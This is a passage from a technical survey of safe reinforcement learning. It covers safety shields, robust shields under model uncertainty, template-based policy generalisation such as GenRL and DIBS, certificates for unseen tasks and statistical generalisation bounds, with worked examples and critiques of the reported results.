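Another way to build a shield for continuous states is to divide the state space into cells and calculate a winning region as in the small grid. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) presents a tool that automatically produces compact shields for systems with continuous states and a finite set of actions. Cells that fit the system's motion poorly can make safe actions look unsafe, so for a system that moves in circles, cells based on distance and angle can work better than squares. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space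 Transformation* (2024) changes coordinates in this way and shows that the resulting guarantee carries over to the original system.

When actions are continuous too, a set of safety rules may leave no permitted action in some state. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) checks in advance whether this can happen. For one set of rules, the check showed that states with no permitted action exist, although 500 test runs never reached one.

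Partial observation makes the calculation much larger. If a robot can't tell which of several cells it is in, a shield may permit an action only if it is safe from all of them, so the shield has to track sets of possible states. A grid of 64 cells has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ such sets. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) splits the environment into parts and computes a shield for each. A quarter of the 64-cell grid has only about 65,000 sets, plus those that involve cells just across its border. The paper reports safe learning in environments two orders of magnitude larger than other model-based methods could handle. Computing the shields requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not how probable they are.

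### The guard's model of the environment

Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of shielding is that it needs a model. If B1 in the small grid were icy too, the robot could slip from there onto B2, and a shield built from a model that left out this ice would wrongly allow "down" in A1 and "up" in C1. Zhu and colleagues' proofs also depend on a model, which advances in steps of 0.01 seconds and replaces some of the physics with polynomials. Their guard uses the same model to predict the next state, so an error in the model can affect both the proof and the guard's decisions.

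Software can sometimes generate the model of a simulated environment. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that does this directly from a grid-world simulator. Engineers have to estimate the model of a physical system from data.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) calculates a range for each unknown probability and builds a shield that is safe for every value in these ranges. The shield allows a limited total risk and keeps track of how much remains. Suppose the robot slips on ice with probability 0.1. If it steps onto B2 and leaves as soon as it can, it falls into the hole only by slipping twice in a row, which has probability 0.01. A total risk limit of 0.02 therefore allows two such visits, with a combined risk of 0.0199, but not a third.

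Now suppose the engineer doesn't know the slip probability but has observed 100 slips in 1,000 steps on ice. The 95 per cent confidence interval extends up to about 0.12, which gives a worst-case risk of about 0.014 per visit, so the shield allows only one visit. With 10 slips in 100 steps, the interval extends up to about 0.18 and the worst-case risk is about 0.03, so the shield allows no visits. More data makes the shield less restrictive. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield permits exactly the policies that are safe for all models within the ranges. The guarantee that the true environment is among these models is statistical. In their experiments, shields based on single estimates instead of ranges could let the agent violate the safety limit.

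Learning the model while the shield is in use also creates a trade-off between safety and exploration, because an agent may have to try an action to find out whether it is safe. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this trade-off. *ProSh* (2025) avoids an explicit model, but its guarantee depends on how accurately a second learned component estimates risk, and its theory covers only deterministic environments.

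### Safety without success

A shield can keep a policy safe but prevent it from reaching its goal. Suppose a wall fills B1 in the small grid, the robot starts in A1 and its goal is C1. Every route to the goal crosses the ice or the hole. The original shield blocks them all, so the robot stays in row A forever and never violates the safety specification. A shield that allows a total risk of 0.02 would let the robot cross at B2 and reach the goal with probability 0.99.

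Kim and colleagues measured a similar effect on a simulated robot that has to reach a target among obstacles. They cut off a well-trained policy from its lidar, the laser sensor that measures distances to obstacles, but let the shield keep using it.

| Protection | Reached target | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 78% |
| Shield against collisions | 40% | 0% |
| Also blocks repeated actions | 47% | 1% |
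| Also picks the safe action closest to the policy's choice | 69% | 1% |

With the first shield, most runs timed out because the robot kept moving back and forth. The rule against repeating an action in the same place helped it escape these loops. Kim and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to obstacles that the lidar's limited number of beams missed. The rules refer only to what the sensor measures, so satisfying them does not guarantee that the path is clear.

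For two well-trained policies with working lidar, the collision shield reduced collisions from 3 per cent to zero and left success rates almost unchanged, at 87 per cent. In another task, where four agents had to swap sides without getting too close to each other, the shield raised success rates from 53–66 per cent to at least 93 per cent. The policies for this task had not learned to avoid collisions, so the shield removed the main cause of failure.

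Carr and colleagues note that a shield cannot by itself force an agent to reach its goal. It can keep the agent out of states from which the goal is unreachable, and under mild assumptions the agent then reaches the goal eventually. One such assumption could be that the agent keeps trying every permitted action with some minimum probability. A trained policy that always picks the same action in the same state may not satisfy this assumption, and can circle inside the safe region indefinitely.

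## Learning policies that extend along a sequence of tasks

When a task's goal moves, an engineer may have to retrain the policy and recheck its guarantee. But many tasks change in a regular way, and researchers have tried to learn the pattern from a few tasks so that the rest need no training of their own.

### A car with a moving start and goal

Subramanian and colleagues write an inductive task family as

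R = (R₀, update_pred, update_init)

where R₀ is the base task, update_pred changes the regions in its specification, and update_init changes its distribution of starting states. The logical form of the specification stays the same throughout. It comes from a small language called SPECTRL, which has "achieve" for reaching a region, "ensuring" for a condition that must always hold, and connectives for sequences and alternatives.

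Suppose a car on a straight road starts at position i in task i and has to settle within 1 unit of position i + 10. Its start and goal both move one unit from each task to the next. At every step the policy reads the position x and moves the car by

v = w·x + b

The values w = −0.5 and b = 5 work for task 0. With them, the car covers half of the remaining distance at each step and is within 1 unit of position 10 after four steps. Task i needs the same w but b = 5 + 0.5i.

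No single pair of values solves every task. At position 10, the car must stay in task 0 but leave for position 20 in task 10. A policy that depends only on the position therefore has to change from task to task. In other families, one policy can be enough because the tasks differ only in how often the agent has to repeat the same manoeuvre.

### State machines that repeat a loop

Inala, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize*, studied families of this second kind. In their main example, a car has to leave a space between two parked cars. The tighter the space, the more often it has to move forwards and backwards before it can get out. Their policy is a state machine, a program with a few modes. Each mode has an action and conditions for switching to another mode:

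| Mode | Velocity | Steering | Condition for switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: forward, left | 2.4 | 0.35 | Close to the car in front: go to mode 2. Clear of the space: go to mode 3 |
| 2: backward, right | −2.0 | −0.09 | Close to the car behind: go to mode 1 |
| 3: forward, right | 1.6 | −0.35 | Parallel to the lane: stop |

The car alternates between modes 1 and 2 until it has room to leave. Because the program doesn't fix the number of repetitions, it can work in a tighter space than any used in training.

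Such programs are hard to learn because the choice of modes and conditions is discrete. When Inala and colleagues optimised a state machine directly, it performed poorly even on the training tasks. They split the work between a "teacher" and a "student". The teacher uses a known model of the car to compute a separate plan for each of several starting situations. A plan is a fixed list of actions and durations with no loop, so it is much easier to optimise. The student fits one state machine to all the plans. It estimates which mode each segment of a plan belongs to, averages the actions within each mode and searches for conditions that reproduce the switching times.

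The plans may have nothing in common that a small program could capture. In the next round, the teacher therefore looks for a plan τ that maximises

λR(τ) + log p(τ | π)

where R(τ) is the reward, p(τ | π) is the probability that the current state machine π would produce the plan, and λ sets the balance between the two. In one illustrated run, the best possible reward was 0, and the student scored −0.30 and −0.36 from two starting situations. After another round it scored −0.15 and −0.04.

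Inala and colleagues tested the method on six control problems, with test conditions outside the training range. On four, the state machine succeeded in all 1,000 test runs. On the other two, in which a small quadcopter flies through an obstacle course, some runs ended in collisions late in the course. On all but two of the six problems, ordinary neural policies mostly did well in training but generalised poorly. All the learned state machines had at most four modes. The number of possible structures grows exponentially with the number of modes, so the method isn't suited to behaviour that needs many modes.

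A later test on the parking problem was less favourable. In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) trained 30 state machines and 15 neural policies and tested each from 100 starting situations in tighter spaces.

| Policy | Average success in training conditions | Average success in tighter spaces | Policies that solved all 100 tighter cases |
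|---|---|---|---|
| State machine | 26% | 16% | 2 of 30 |
| Neural network | 86% | 18% | 0 of 15 |

The two successful state machines support the original idea, since they also solved every training case. But the training procedure rarely found such a program. Inala and colleagues had trained each method five times and reported the run that did best in training. If one run in 15 succeeds, at least one of five runs will succeed about 29 per cent of the time, so this selection can explain only part of the difference.

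Rajabpour and colleagues also question whether loops in a program are necessary. They trained a simple network on small grid worlds and let it see only the neighbouring cells and its own last action. The network then succeeded at four of five tasks on a 100-by-100 grid, where earlier networks that saw the whole grid had failed.

### A template for changing the policy

GenRL, the method of Subramanian and colleagues, generates a different policy for each task. It doesn't need a model of the environment, only the ability to run policies in it. The method rests on the hypothesis that if a fixed rule turns each task into the next, a fixed rule may also turn each policy into the next. Let [πᵢ] be the list of all weights of the policy network for task i. GenRL looks for a polynomial rule

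[πᵢ₊₁] = κₘ ⊙ [πᵢ]ᵐ + … + κ₁ ⊙ [πᵢ] + κ₀

where ⊙ means that each weight has its own coefficients. This template and the policy for task 0 together form a policy generator. Applying the template 15 times to the weights for task 0 gives the policy for task 15. All the GenRL experiments used m = 1, so each weight is multiplied by one number and then increased by another.

For the car on the straight road, a perfect template is

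wᵢ₊₁ = 1·wᵢ + 0
bᵢ₊₁ = 1·bᵢ + 0.5

These four coefficients and the base policy solve every task in the family. If training produces a multiplier of 1.05 instead of 1 for w and gets everything else right, the car settles about 0.5 units short of its goal in task 1, which is close enough. In task 2 it settles 1.1 units short and fails. By task 15, w is 1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08 times as large as it should be. The goal is at 25, but the car backs up from its start at 15 and settles near 12. From task 29 on, it never settles, because each correction overshoots by more than the one before.

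A training task far along the sequence limits this error. To succeed in task 15, the car needs a multiplier of at most about 1.0027. With that multiplier, it also succeeds in every task from 0 to 14, but in task 60 it stops more than ten units short. In this example, unseen tasks between two training tasks are therefore easier than unseen tasks beyond the last one.

### How GenRL trains the template

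GenRL first trains the base policy by ordinary reinforcement learning. It then adjusts the coefficients by random search:

1. Pick a small random change to the coefficients. Add it to get one candidate template and subtract it to get another.
2. Use each candidate to generate policies for all the training tasks, and run them.
3. Combine each candidate's rewards into one score with a "softmin", a smooth version of the minimum that depends mostly on the worst task.
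4. After several such pairs, move the coefficients towards the changes that scored better, and repeat.

In the car example, a search whose current multiplier is 1.05 might compare 1.06 with 1.04. The car stops closer to its goals with 1.04, so the search lowers the multiplier.

Sometimes neighbouring tasks need quite different policies. In one family of tasks, the agent must pass through one of two regions to reach its goal, and it starts further right in each successive task. The better route goes through the left region up to task 4 and through the right region after that. Changing the policy's weights gradually from task to task does not produce this switch. GenRL therefore splits the specification into short stages, learns a base policy and a template for each, and trains a decision tree to choose the route from the task number i. The tree learned the correct rule, which is to go left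 when i ≤ 4.

### Counting solved tasks

Subramanian and colleagues count a task as solved if the policy satisfies the specification in more than 90 per cent of 1,000 runs, so the policy may still fail in almost one run in ten. The following counts come from families with six training tasks each.

| Family | Unseen tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Reach a goal, with start and goal moving | Up to 99 |
| Reach a fixed goal past an obstacle, with the start moving | 22 |
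| Visit five points in order | 5 |
| Choose between two routes to a fixed goal | 7 |
| Choose between two routes to a moving goal | 5 |
| Make two such choices in a row | 5 |
| Pendulum with changing physical parameters | 20 |
| CartPole with changing physical parameters | 14 |
| Acrobot (a two-link pendulum) with changing physical parameters | 10 |

The paper divides these counts by the number of training tasks, so a count of 99 becomes a "generalization rate" of 1,650 per cent. This isn't a success rate, because it excludes the number of unseen tasks the policies failed.

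The baselines included the state machines of Inala and colleagues, two meta-learning methods (MAML and VariBAD), and two methods that give the policy its goal as an input (C-Learning and HER). The state machines performed adequately when the start and goal moved together, but failed when only the start moved. VariBAD was competitive when the task was to visit a single point, but got worse as the number of points grew. No baseline generalised meaningfully on the route-choice tasks. Giving a single policy the task number as an extra input, without a template, helped only slightly.

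In a task where a robot arm moves a tower of eight blocks, GenRL trained on the top four blocks and then had to move the other four. VariBAD and HER solved about as many unseen tasks as GenRL, but GenRL used only about 10,000 training steps, compared with 100,000 for VariBAD and over a million for HER.

### Why joint training became unstable

Adding training tasks made GenRL's training less stable, although more tasks should determine the template more precisely. Subramanian explains in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* that the method evaluates a template only through the policies it generates. Early in training these policies are poor, so their rewards contain little information about how to improve the template. The rewards from different tasks can also conflict, and a single score does not show which task needs which change.

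Applying the template repeatedly probably makes this worse. Raising a multiplier from 1 to 1.01 changes a weight by 1 per cent in task 1 and by 64 per cent in task 50. A step large enough to improve the policy for an early task can therefore ruin the policy for a late one.

GenRL also depends on one learning algorithm, a random search called ARS. On the robot arm with taller towers, ARS often fails to learn a good controller, which leaves nothing useful for training the template.

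### Separate teachers

*Decoupled Behavioral Cloning for Scalable Inductive Generalization in RL from Specifications* proposes a remedy called DIBS, which trains a separate teacher policy for each training task before fitting the template. Developers can train the teachers with any reinforcement learning algorithm. The template has a fixed target because the teachers no longer change during its training.

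Independent teachers create a new difficulty, because many different sets of weights can solve the same task. For example, if two hidden neurons swap places along with their connections, the network computes the same function, but its list of weights is different. One template can't follow a series of such arbitrary changes. DIBS therefore adds a penalty to each teacher's training objective:

loss = loss of the single task + λ‖π̂ᵢ − π̂ₚ‖²

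Here π̂ᵢ and π̂ₚ are the weights of the current teacher and the teacher for the previous training task. The penalty favours solutions that need only a small change from one teacher to the next.

DIBS then collects states from each teacher's successful runs, from its earlier exploration and from random starting positions. This variety matters because a generated policy, like VIPER's trees, may enter states its teacher seldom visits. But the teacher's actions may be poor in unfamiliar states, so DIBS trains a small classifier to tell states in successful runs from those in unsuccessful ones, and uses it to filter out doubtful states. For each remaining state s, DIBS records the teacher's action a.

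Finally, it fits the coefficients by behavioural cloning, which means training a policy to imitate recorded actions. With Dᵢ as the set of records for task i, it minimises

Σᵢ (1/|Dᵢ|) Σ ‖πᵢ(s) − a‖²

where πᵢ is the policy that the template generates for task i, and the inner sum runs over all the pairs (s, a) in Dᵢ. This is ordinary supervised learning. It shows for every recorded state how far the generated action is from the intended one, whereas GenRL gets a single score for each candidate template.

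### Results with separate teachers

The experiments covered a simple car, a robot arm and two simulated drones, the more complex of which has five state variables. Each result is an average over ten random seeds. The table shows the number of tasks DIBS solved divided by the number each alternative solved, across all benchmarks combined.

| Alternative | Training tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
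| GenRL | 3.82 | 6.19 |
| VariBAD | 3.02 | 3.04 |
| MAML | 10.83 | 14.04 |
| Behavioural cloning of one policy, without a template | 3.94 | Alternative solved none |
| ARS, one policy for all tasks | Alternative solved none | Alternative solved none |

These ratios don't show what share of the unseen tasks DIBS solved. A factor of six could mean six tasks instead of one, or 60 instead of ten. The comparison also puts MAML and VariBAD at a disadvantage, because meta-learning methods are meant to adapt after a little experience of a new task, and here they got none. When the agent had to visit only one point, VariBAD did slightly better than DIBS.

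The penalty on differences between teachers was essential. On the simpler drone, the best run with the penalty solved 26 unseen tasks, compared with 3 for the best run without it.

In another experiment, a car starts below an obstacle and has to reach a goal above it, and its starting position moves to the right from task to task. The early tasks require driving around the left side and the later ones around the right. The specification has no intermediate regions for a decision tree to choose between, and GenRL often learned to go left in every task. The penalty would have been a hindrance here, so the researchers trained the teachers without it. They then sorted the teachers' routes into two groups and fitted a template to each. The resulting policies switched sides at the correct point.

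DIBS still depends on good teachers, so one failed teacher can spoil the data for the template. More training tasks may also require larger networks, which make a smooth template harder to fit. The networks in these experiments were small, from 8 hidden neurons for the car and the robot arm to two layers of 128 neurons for the more complex drone.

### Candidates without proofs

GenRL and DIBS produce candidate policies for unseen tasks but do not prove that those policies work. Simulations of one task can support a statistical guarantee for that task but not for the next one, even if the same template generated both policies. A small imitation error does not guarantee success either, because small deviations can add up over a run.

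An engineer with a model of an unseen task could try to verify the policy generated for it with the methods for single policies. The engineer would have to repeat the proof for every task, because neither method provides a proof by induction along the sequence. Subramanian and colleagues leave theoretical guarantees for GenRL to future work. Separate research examines certificates of correct generalisation and the limits on possible guarantees.

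## What can be certified about tasks the policy has not seen

GenRL can generate a policy for task 1,000 after training on a handful of tasks, but someone still has to check whether that policy works. In *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, Subramanian and colleagues propose a "certificate of correct generalization", which combines features of the ranking and barrier functions used for single tasks with a condition that links each task to the next. Despite its name, the certificate doesn't prove that a policy will solve a new task. Other guarantees extend to new tasks, but they need something more, such as a random sample of tasks or an argument that holds for every task number.

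### The four conditions

The certificate applies to deterministic environments, where an action in a given state has only one possible result. A run that enters an unsafe state can never leave it. Each task i comes with a possibly empty set of demonstrations, which are recorded runs.

The certificate C(s, i) assigns a number to every state s and task number i. It has to meet four conditions:

1. C(s, i) ≥ 0 at every safe state on a demonstration of task i.
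2. For some fixed εᵢ > 0, C falls by more than εᵢ at every step of a demonstration of task i until the goal, without becoming negative.
3. C falls from each task to the next.
4. C(s, i) < 0 at every unsafe state s, for every i.

Suppose an agent walks along a line from position 3 to its goal at 0, and position 5 is unsafe. Let C equal the position, except at 5, where it is −1. Along the walk, C takes the values 3, 2, 1 and 0. C meets conditions 1, 2 and 4 with ε = 0.5.

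The paper gives two versions of condition 3. In the text, the value at the goal of task i must exceed the value at the start of task i + 1, but in the printed formula it must exceed the value at the goal of task i + 1. The text's version is stricter, because values fall on the way to each goal. For example, values that fall from 10 to 8 in task 0 and from 9 to 7 in task 1 satisfy the formula (8 > 7) but not the text (8 < 9). The training loss uses the text's version.

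The theorem is that if a certificate exists for a set of demonstrations, every demonstration in the set solves its task. As with a ranking function, the decrease in C forces the run to reach the goal within C(s₀, i)/εᵢ steps, rounded up, where s₀ is the run's starting state. In the example, the limit is 3/0.5 = 6 steps. Because C is never negative on the way, condition 4 implies that the run never enters an unsafe state. The proof doesn't use condition 3.

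### Which runs the theorem covers

The theorem does not cover a task without demonstrations, because conditions 1 to 3 then have no runs to apply to. The evaluation method requires that its test tasks have no demonstrations, so the theorem covers none of them.

No exact certificate can exist for a set that contains a failed demonstration, because the theorem would then prove that the failed run succeeded. The contradiction occurs at the step into the unsafe state, where condition 2 requires a value of at least zero and condition 4 requires a negative one. Subramanian and colleagues still train on both failed and successful runs, because the network has to learn where C should be negative. Their loss function avoids the contradiction by requiring a decrease only between two safe states, so even a network with zero loss would not be a certificate for the whole training set.

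Some sets of successful runs have no certificate either. If one run passes through state A and later state B, and another passes through B and later A, a certificate C would have to be both higher and lower at A than at B. A planner can produce such a pair of runs.

Condition 3, in the version described in the text, causes a further difficulty when the family of tasks is endless. Let aᵢ be the value at the start of a demonstration of task i, gᵢ the value at its goal, and nᵢ the number of steps between them. The values form a single descending chain:

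a₀ > g₀ > a₁ > g₁ > a₂ > … ≥ 0

Condition 2 makes each drop aᵢ − gᵢ larger than nᵢεᵢ. All the drops together cannot exceed a₀, so

n₀ε₀ + n₁ε₁ + n₂ε₂ + … ≤ a₀

If a₀ is 100, every task takes ten steps and εᵢ is always 0.1, then each task uses up more than 1 unit, so there can be at most 99 tasks. In an infinite family of tasks, εᵢ has to shrink towards zero, for example by halving from each task to the next. A neural network would then have to reproduce smaller and smaller differences. The printed formula avoids this because it allows each task to start from a high value again.

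### Violation rates as an evaluation method

Subramanian and colleagues measure how often policies violate the conditions on unseen tasks. They first train the certificate, an LSTM (a neural network for sequences), on a planner's runs in earlier tasks. The definition requires a single value for each state and task, but an LSTM has a memory, so the value it gives a state can depend on earlier states. The procedure doesn't include a proof that the trained network meets the conditions.

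| Environment | State variables | Training tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4 | 5 | 15 |
| Simplified car | 2 | 5 | 15 |
| Two-link robot arm | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Seven-joint robot arm | 8 | 4 | 6 |

The researchers compared ten algorithms and repeated each experiment ten times. Six are designed to generalise: GenRL, the state machines of Inala and colleagues, MAML, VariBAD, C-Learning and HER. The other four are PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and three versions of the random search ARS. In every experiment, algorithms with lower violation rates tended to solve more unseen tasks. GenRL and VariBAD consistently had low violation rates when there was no obstacle. When there were obstacles, most algorithms did poorly even with the simplified car, and some runs had violation rates above 90 per cent.

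Part of this correlation is built into the method. After a collision, every remaining step counts as a violation, so a crash both fails the task and raises the violation rate. The method also has to run each policy on the unseen tasks, which already shows whether the policy succeeds. It adds diagnostic information by marking the states at which a run stopped making progress, but a marked state isn't necessarily a mistake. For example, a policy that passes an obstacle on the right may violate a certificate trained on runs that pass it on the left.

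An earlier workshop version from 2025, *Certification-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, contains some evidence that the choice of demonstrations matters. Subramanian, Zikelic and Bansal trained some certificates on a planner's runs and others on runs of the algorithm under test. The planner's certificates typically produced more violations. Violations made up 4.56 per cent of steps with GenRL on the car and 3.57 per cent with VariBAD on the two-link arm. But the paper counts a task as "passed" if its run has few violations, so the agreement between passes and low violation rates is not independent evidence.

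The workshop version has no unsafe states and therefore no condition 4. It claims that a certificate exists if and only if the policies solve their tasks with probability 1, whereas the 2026 version claims only that a certificate implies that the demonstrations succeed. However, the workshop version's definition starts from runs that have already reached their goals. Its proof sketch also gives the goal of each task the same value as the start of the next, although condition 3 requires the goal's value to be higher. This error is easy to fix by choosing a goal value slightly above that of the next start.

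Subramanian describes the current certificates as a way to assess and compare generalisation. He plans to build a learner-verifier loop in which violations would help correct the template that generates the policies.

### An inductive proof for a car on a line

A proof by induction for a whole family needs a base case, which shows that the policy for task 0 works, and a step that carries this success from any task i to task i + 1. The car from the previous section is simple enough for such a proof. In task i it starts at position i and has to come within 1 unit of position i + 10. At each step, its policy moves it by

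πᵢ(x) = −0.5x + 5 + 0.5i

In task 0, the car visits positions 0, 5, 7.5, 8.75 and 9.375, and the last is within 1 unit of 10. This is the base case. For the step, compare the policies for neighbouring tasks:

πᵢ₊₁(x) = −0.5x + 5 + 0.5i + 0.5 = πᵢ(x − 1)

At each position, the car in task i + 1 makes the move that the car in task i would make one unit further left. It also starts one unit further right, so its run is the earlier run shifted right by one unit. The goal shifts by the same amount, so the car reaches it in the same number of steps. This holds for every i, so the policies solve task 1,000,000 with the same certainty as task 1.

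Successful tests can't replace the step. As the previous section showed, a template with a multiplier of 1.0027 instead of 1 solves every task from 0 to 15 but fails task 60.

An obstacle can break the step from one task to the next even if the template is perfect. Suppose an unsafe pothole lies at 22.5, outside every goal region. The pothole stays in place while the runs shift, so comparing neighbouring tasks no longer proves safety. Tasks 0 to 14 still succeed because none of their runs lands on 22.5. (Like the discrete-time certificates, this model ignores what happens between steps.) In task 15, the car visits 15, 20 and then 22.5, where it hits the pothole. An engineer who had tested only the first 15 tasks would have found no failures. Subramanian and colleagues' definition keeps the unsafe states fixed, so the same problem can arise in any of their families with an obstacle.

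A computer can also check a parameterised process one instance at a time. Here it only has to calculate the runs for tasks 0 to 22, and it finds a single failure, in task 15. From task 23 onwards, the car starts beyond the pothole and never moves back, so the shift argument applies again with task 23 as its base case. The 23 checks and the induction prove that every task except 15 succeeds.

Without the induction, the checks would cover only those 23 tasks. Checking many tasks can also take a long time. CORA took 412 seconds on one robot-navigation controller, and at that rate a hundred tasks would take more than 11 hours.

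For the road without a pothole, a single formula also gives a ranking function for every task:

Vᵢ(x) = |x − (i + 10)|

V is the distance to the goal's centre, and it halves at every step. Outside the goal region V is more than 1, so each step reduces it by more than 0.5. It starts at 10 in every task, which proves that the car arrives within 20 steps. But these functions violate both versions of condition 3, because V is 0.625 at the end of each run and 10 at the start of the next, and the values at the goals are all equal. A proof about the whole family therefore needs the conditions within a task to hold for every i, but it does not need values that fall from task to task.

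Such a proof is much harder for a neural policy. GenRL applies its template i times, so the network's weights depend on powers of the template's coefficients. Ordinary network verifiers need fixed numerical weights, but an inductive step would have to cover all values of i at once. A symmetry like the car's would avoid this problem, but either the trained template would have to preserve the symmetry exactly or the proof would have to bound the error for every i.

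### Statistical bounds for randomly drawn tasks

If an engineer can draw tasks at random, statistics can provide a guarantee for new ones. Kostas, Chandak and colleagues (2021), in *High Confidence Generalization for Reinforcement Learning*, assume that training and new tasks come from the same probability distribution. Their algorithms give probabilistic guarantees, for several definitions of safety, that the agent will generalise safely to new tasks.

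*Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accounts separately for the uncertainty caused by a limited number of runs on each sampled task and by a limited number of tasks. The method first calculates a lower confidence bound on the policy's performance in each sampled task. It then counts how many of these bounds fall below a required level and uses that count to bound the probability that the policy reaches the level in a new task.

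Suppose the policy should succeed in at least 90 per cent of runs on each task. The engineer draws 100 tasks at random from the distribution and runs the policy 73 times on each, without a failure. If the true success rate on a task were below 90 per cent, the chance of 73 successes in a row would be less than 0.0005. Across 100 tasks, the chance that any such task passes all its runs is therefore below 5 per cent. If fewer than 97 per cent of all tasks met the requirement, the chance of drawing 100 that do would also be below 5 per cent. The two chances of error total less than 10 per cent, so the engineer can be at least 90 per cent confident that the policy meets the requirement on at least 97 per cent of tasks from the distribution.

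Greater confidence about each task requires relatively few extra runs. For an error probability of 0.01 per task, 44 successful runs are enough, and for 0.001, 66 are enough.

The bound permits some tasks to fail, and it doesn't identify them. If the engineer draws task numbers between 0 and 99, the car with the pothole succeeds in 99 of the 100 tasks, so a bound of 97 per cent is correct even though task 15 fails every time. The first 15 tasks in order would not be a random sample. In an endless family, no distribution can give every task the same probability. Most of the probability must fall on a finite number of tasks, and the bound gives little information about the rest.

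These calculations also assume that the tasks used for evaluation played no part in training. Otherwise, the policy may have fitted them by chance, and the bound has to allow for all the policies that training could have produced. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) does this by giving models with shorter descriptions a larger share of the permitted error. In a simple version of the calculation, with scores between 0 and 1, the average score on new tasks is lower than on m random training tasks by at most

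√((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

with confidence 1 − δ, where C is the length of the policy's description in bits. For 10,000 tasks, 1,000 bits and 95 per cent confidence, the limit is about 0.19. For 100,000 bits it exceeds 1, so the bound is useless.

Another approach assumes that the tasks are similar. Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, consider tasks with the same deterministic transitions and a policy that does almost as well on average as the best policy for each task. With high probability, their algorithm finds a policy whose average reward is lower than that policy's by at most

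ε + 2αH + 3βH

Here H is the number of steps, α and β describe how far the tasks may differ, and ε is the error from sampling. With H = 50 and α = β = 0.001, differences between tasks can cause a loss of up to 0.25. With α = β = 0.01, the permitted loss is 2.5, so the theorem guarantees nothing if the highest possible reward is 1. The guarantee also applies to the average over tasks, so the policy can do worse on individual tasks.

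### Planners composed of trained policies

New tasks sometimes consist of familiar parts in a new arrangement. *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that must move through rooms to reach a distant goal. The map of how the rooms connect is known, but the dynamics inside each room, such as the movements of other robots, are not. The agent can practise in a simulator.

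Reinforcement learning trains policies to leave a room through a chosen exit without entering a bad state. At the same time, it learns a small finite model of the room, in which a computer can calculate each policy's value exactly. The value is the discounted probability of success, so a successful exit after n steps counts as γⁿ.

A planner then treats each room as a single step. Suppose one route passes through two rooms with a value of 0.8 each, and another through three rooms with a value of 0.9 each. The values multiply to 0.64 and 0.729, so the planner picks the longer route. It also has to track which door the agent used to enter each room, because a policy may be safe from one door and unsafe from another. If the map or the goal changes, the planner can compute a new plan without further training of the policies.

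The guarantee depends on the transition loss L, which measures how far the small model's predictions of the next state differ from reality on average. Under the policy, the average difference between the value in the model and in the environment is at most

γL / (1 − γ)

The true L is unknown, but about 15,000 sampled steps are enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it is at most 0.01 above the estimate. Another theorem extends the guarantee to the composed controller. It assumes that training in each room covered the states the agent will visit when it follows the plan, and it adds an error term that depends on how well the model predicts the situation when the agent enters a room.

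Delgrange and colleagues tested the method in a grid world and in the video game Doom, with four policies in each, one per direction. They trained the grid-world policies with nine rooms and the Doom policies with eight opponents, then reused them in harder versions of each environment. The table shows selected results, and each measured value is an average over 30 runs.

| Environment | Rooms | Opponents | Reached goal | Predicted value | Measured value |
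|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 9 | 11 | 70% | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| Grid world | 25 | 23 | 57% | 0.346 | 0.008 |
| Grid world | 49 | 47 | 3% | 0.004 | 0.000006 |
| Doom | 8 | 8 | 89% | 0.242 | 0.234 |
| Doom | 8 | 14 | 78% | 0.165 | 0.167 |
| Doom | 8 | 20 | 39% | 0.087 | 0.069 |

The predictions are accurate in Doom but far too high in the grid world. The theorem does not guarantee the accuracy in Doom. The reported bounds on L range from 0.32 to 0.78 and the discount factor was 0.99, so even the lowest bound allows a difference of about 32 between values that must lie between 0 and 1. The formula rules out nothing unless L is below about 0.01. Extra opponents also change a room's dynamics, so a bound estimated with eight opponents may not hold with 20. The theory identifies which error to reduce during training, but the evidence for these controllers comes from measurements.

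An engineer who knows the transition probabilities can use proofs instead. Delgrange and colleagues describe CLAPS, a method that composes policies using certificates called reach-avoid supermartingales. In the simplest case, each policy's goal region lies inside the region where the next policy's certificate applies, and the proved probabilities multiply. If each stage is guaranteed to succeed with a probability of at least 99 per cent, the guarantee for the whole task is about 90 per cent with ten stages and 61 per cent with 50.

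### Temporal logic and finite samples

Some temporal-logic requirements, such as "never leave the road", have no time limit. Delgrange and colleagues cite proofs by Alur and colleagues (for safety) and by Yang, Littman and Carbin (for linear temporal logic in general) that learning is intractable for such objectives. The proofs apply even to a single task, when the learner knows the environment only through samples and wants a guarantee that a certain number of samples will be enough in any environment.

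Suppose a car has to choose one of two lanes and stay in it forever. In world A, a car in the left lane has a probability of 0.00000001 per step of leaving the road, and the right lane is perfectly safe. In world B, the risks are swapped. In either world, a car in the dangerous lane will eventually leave the road with probability 1.

In either world, a learner that practises for a million steps has at least a 99 per cent chance of seeing no accident. If it sees none, it has the same data in both worlds and so chooses the left lane with the same probability. If that probability is at least one half, the learner makes the wrong choice at least 49 per cent of the time in world A. Otherwise, it does so in world B. A billion steps would be enough to distinguish these two worlds, but not two worlds where accidents are a thousand times rarer. No number of samples is therefore enough for every environment.

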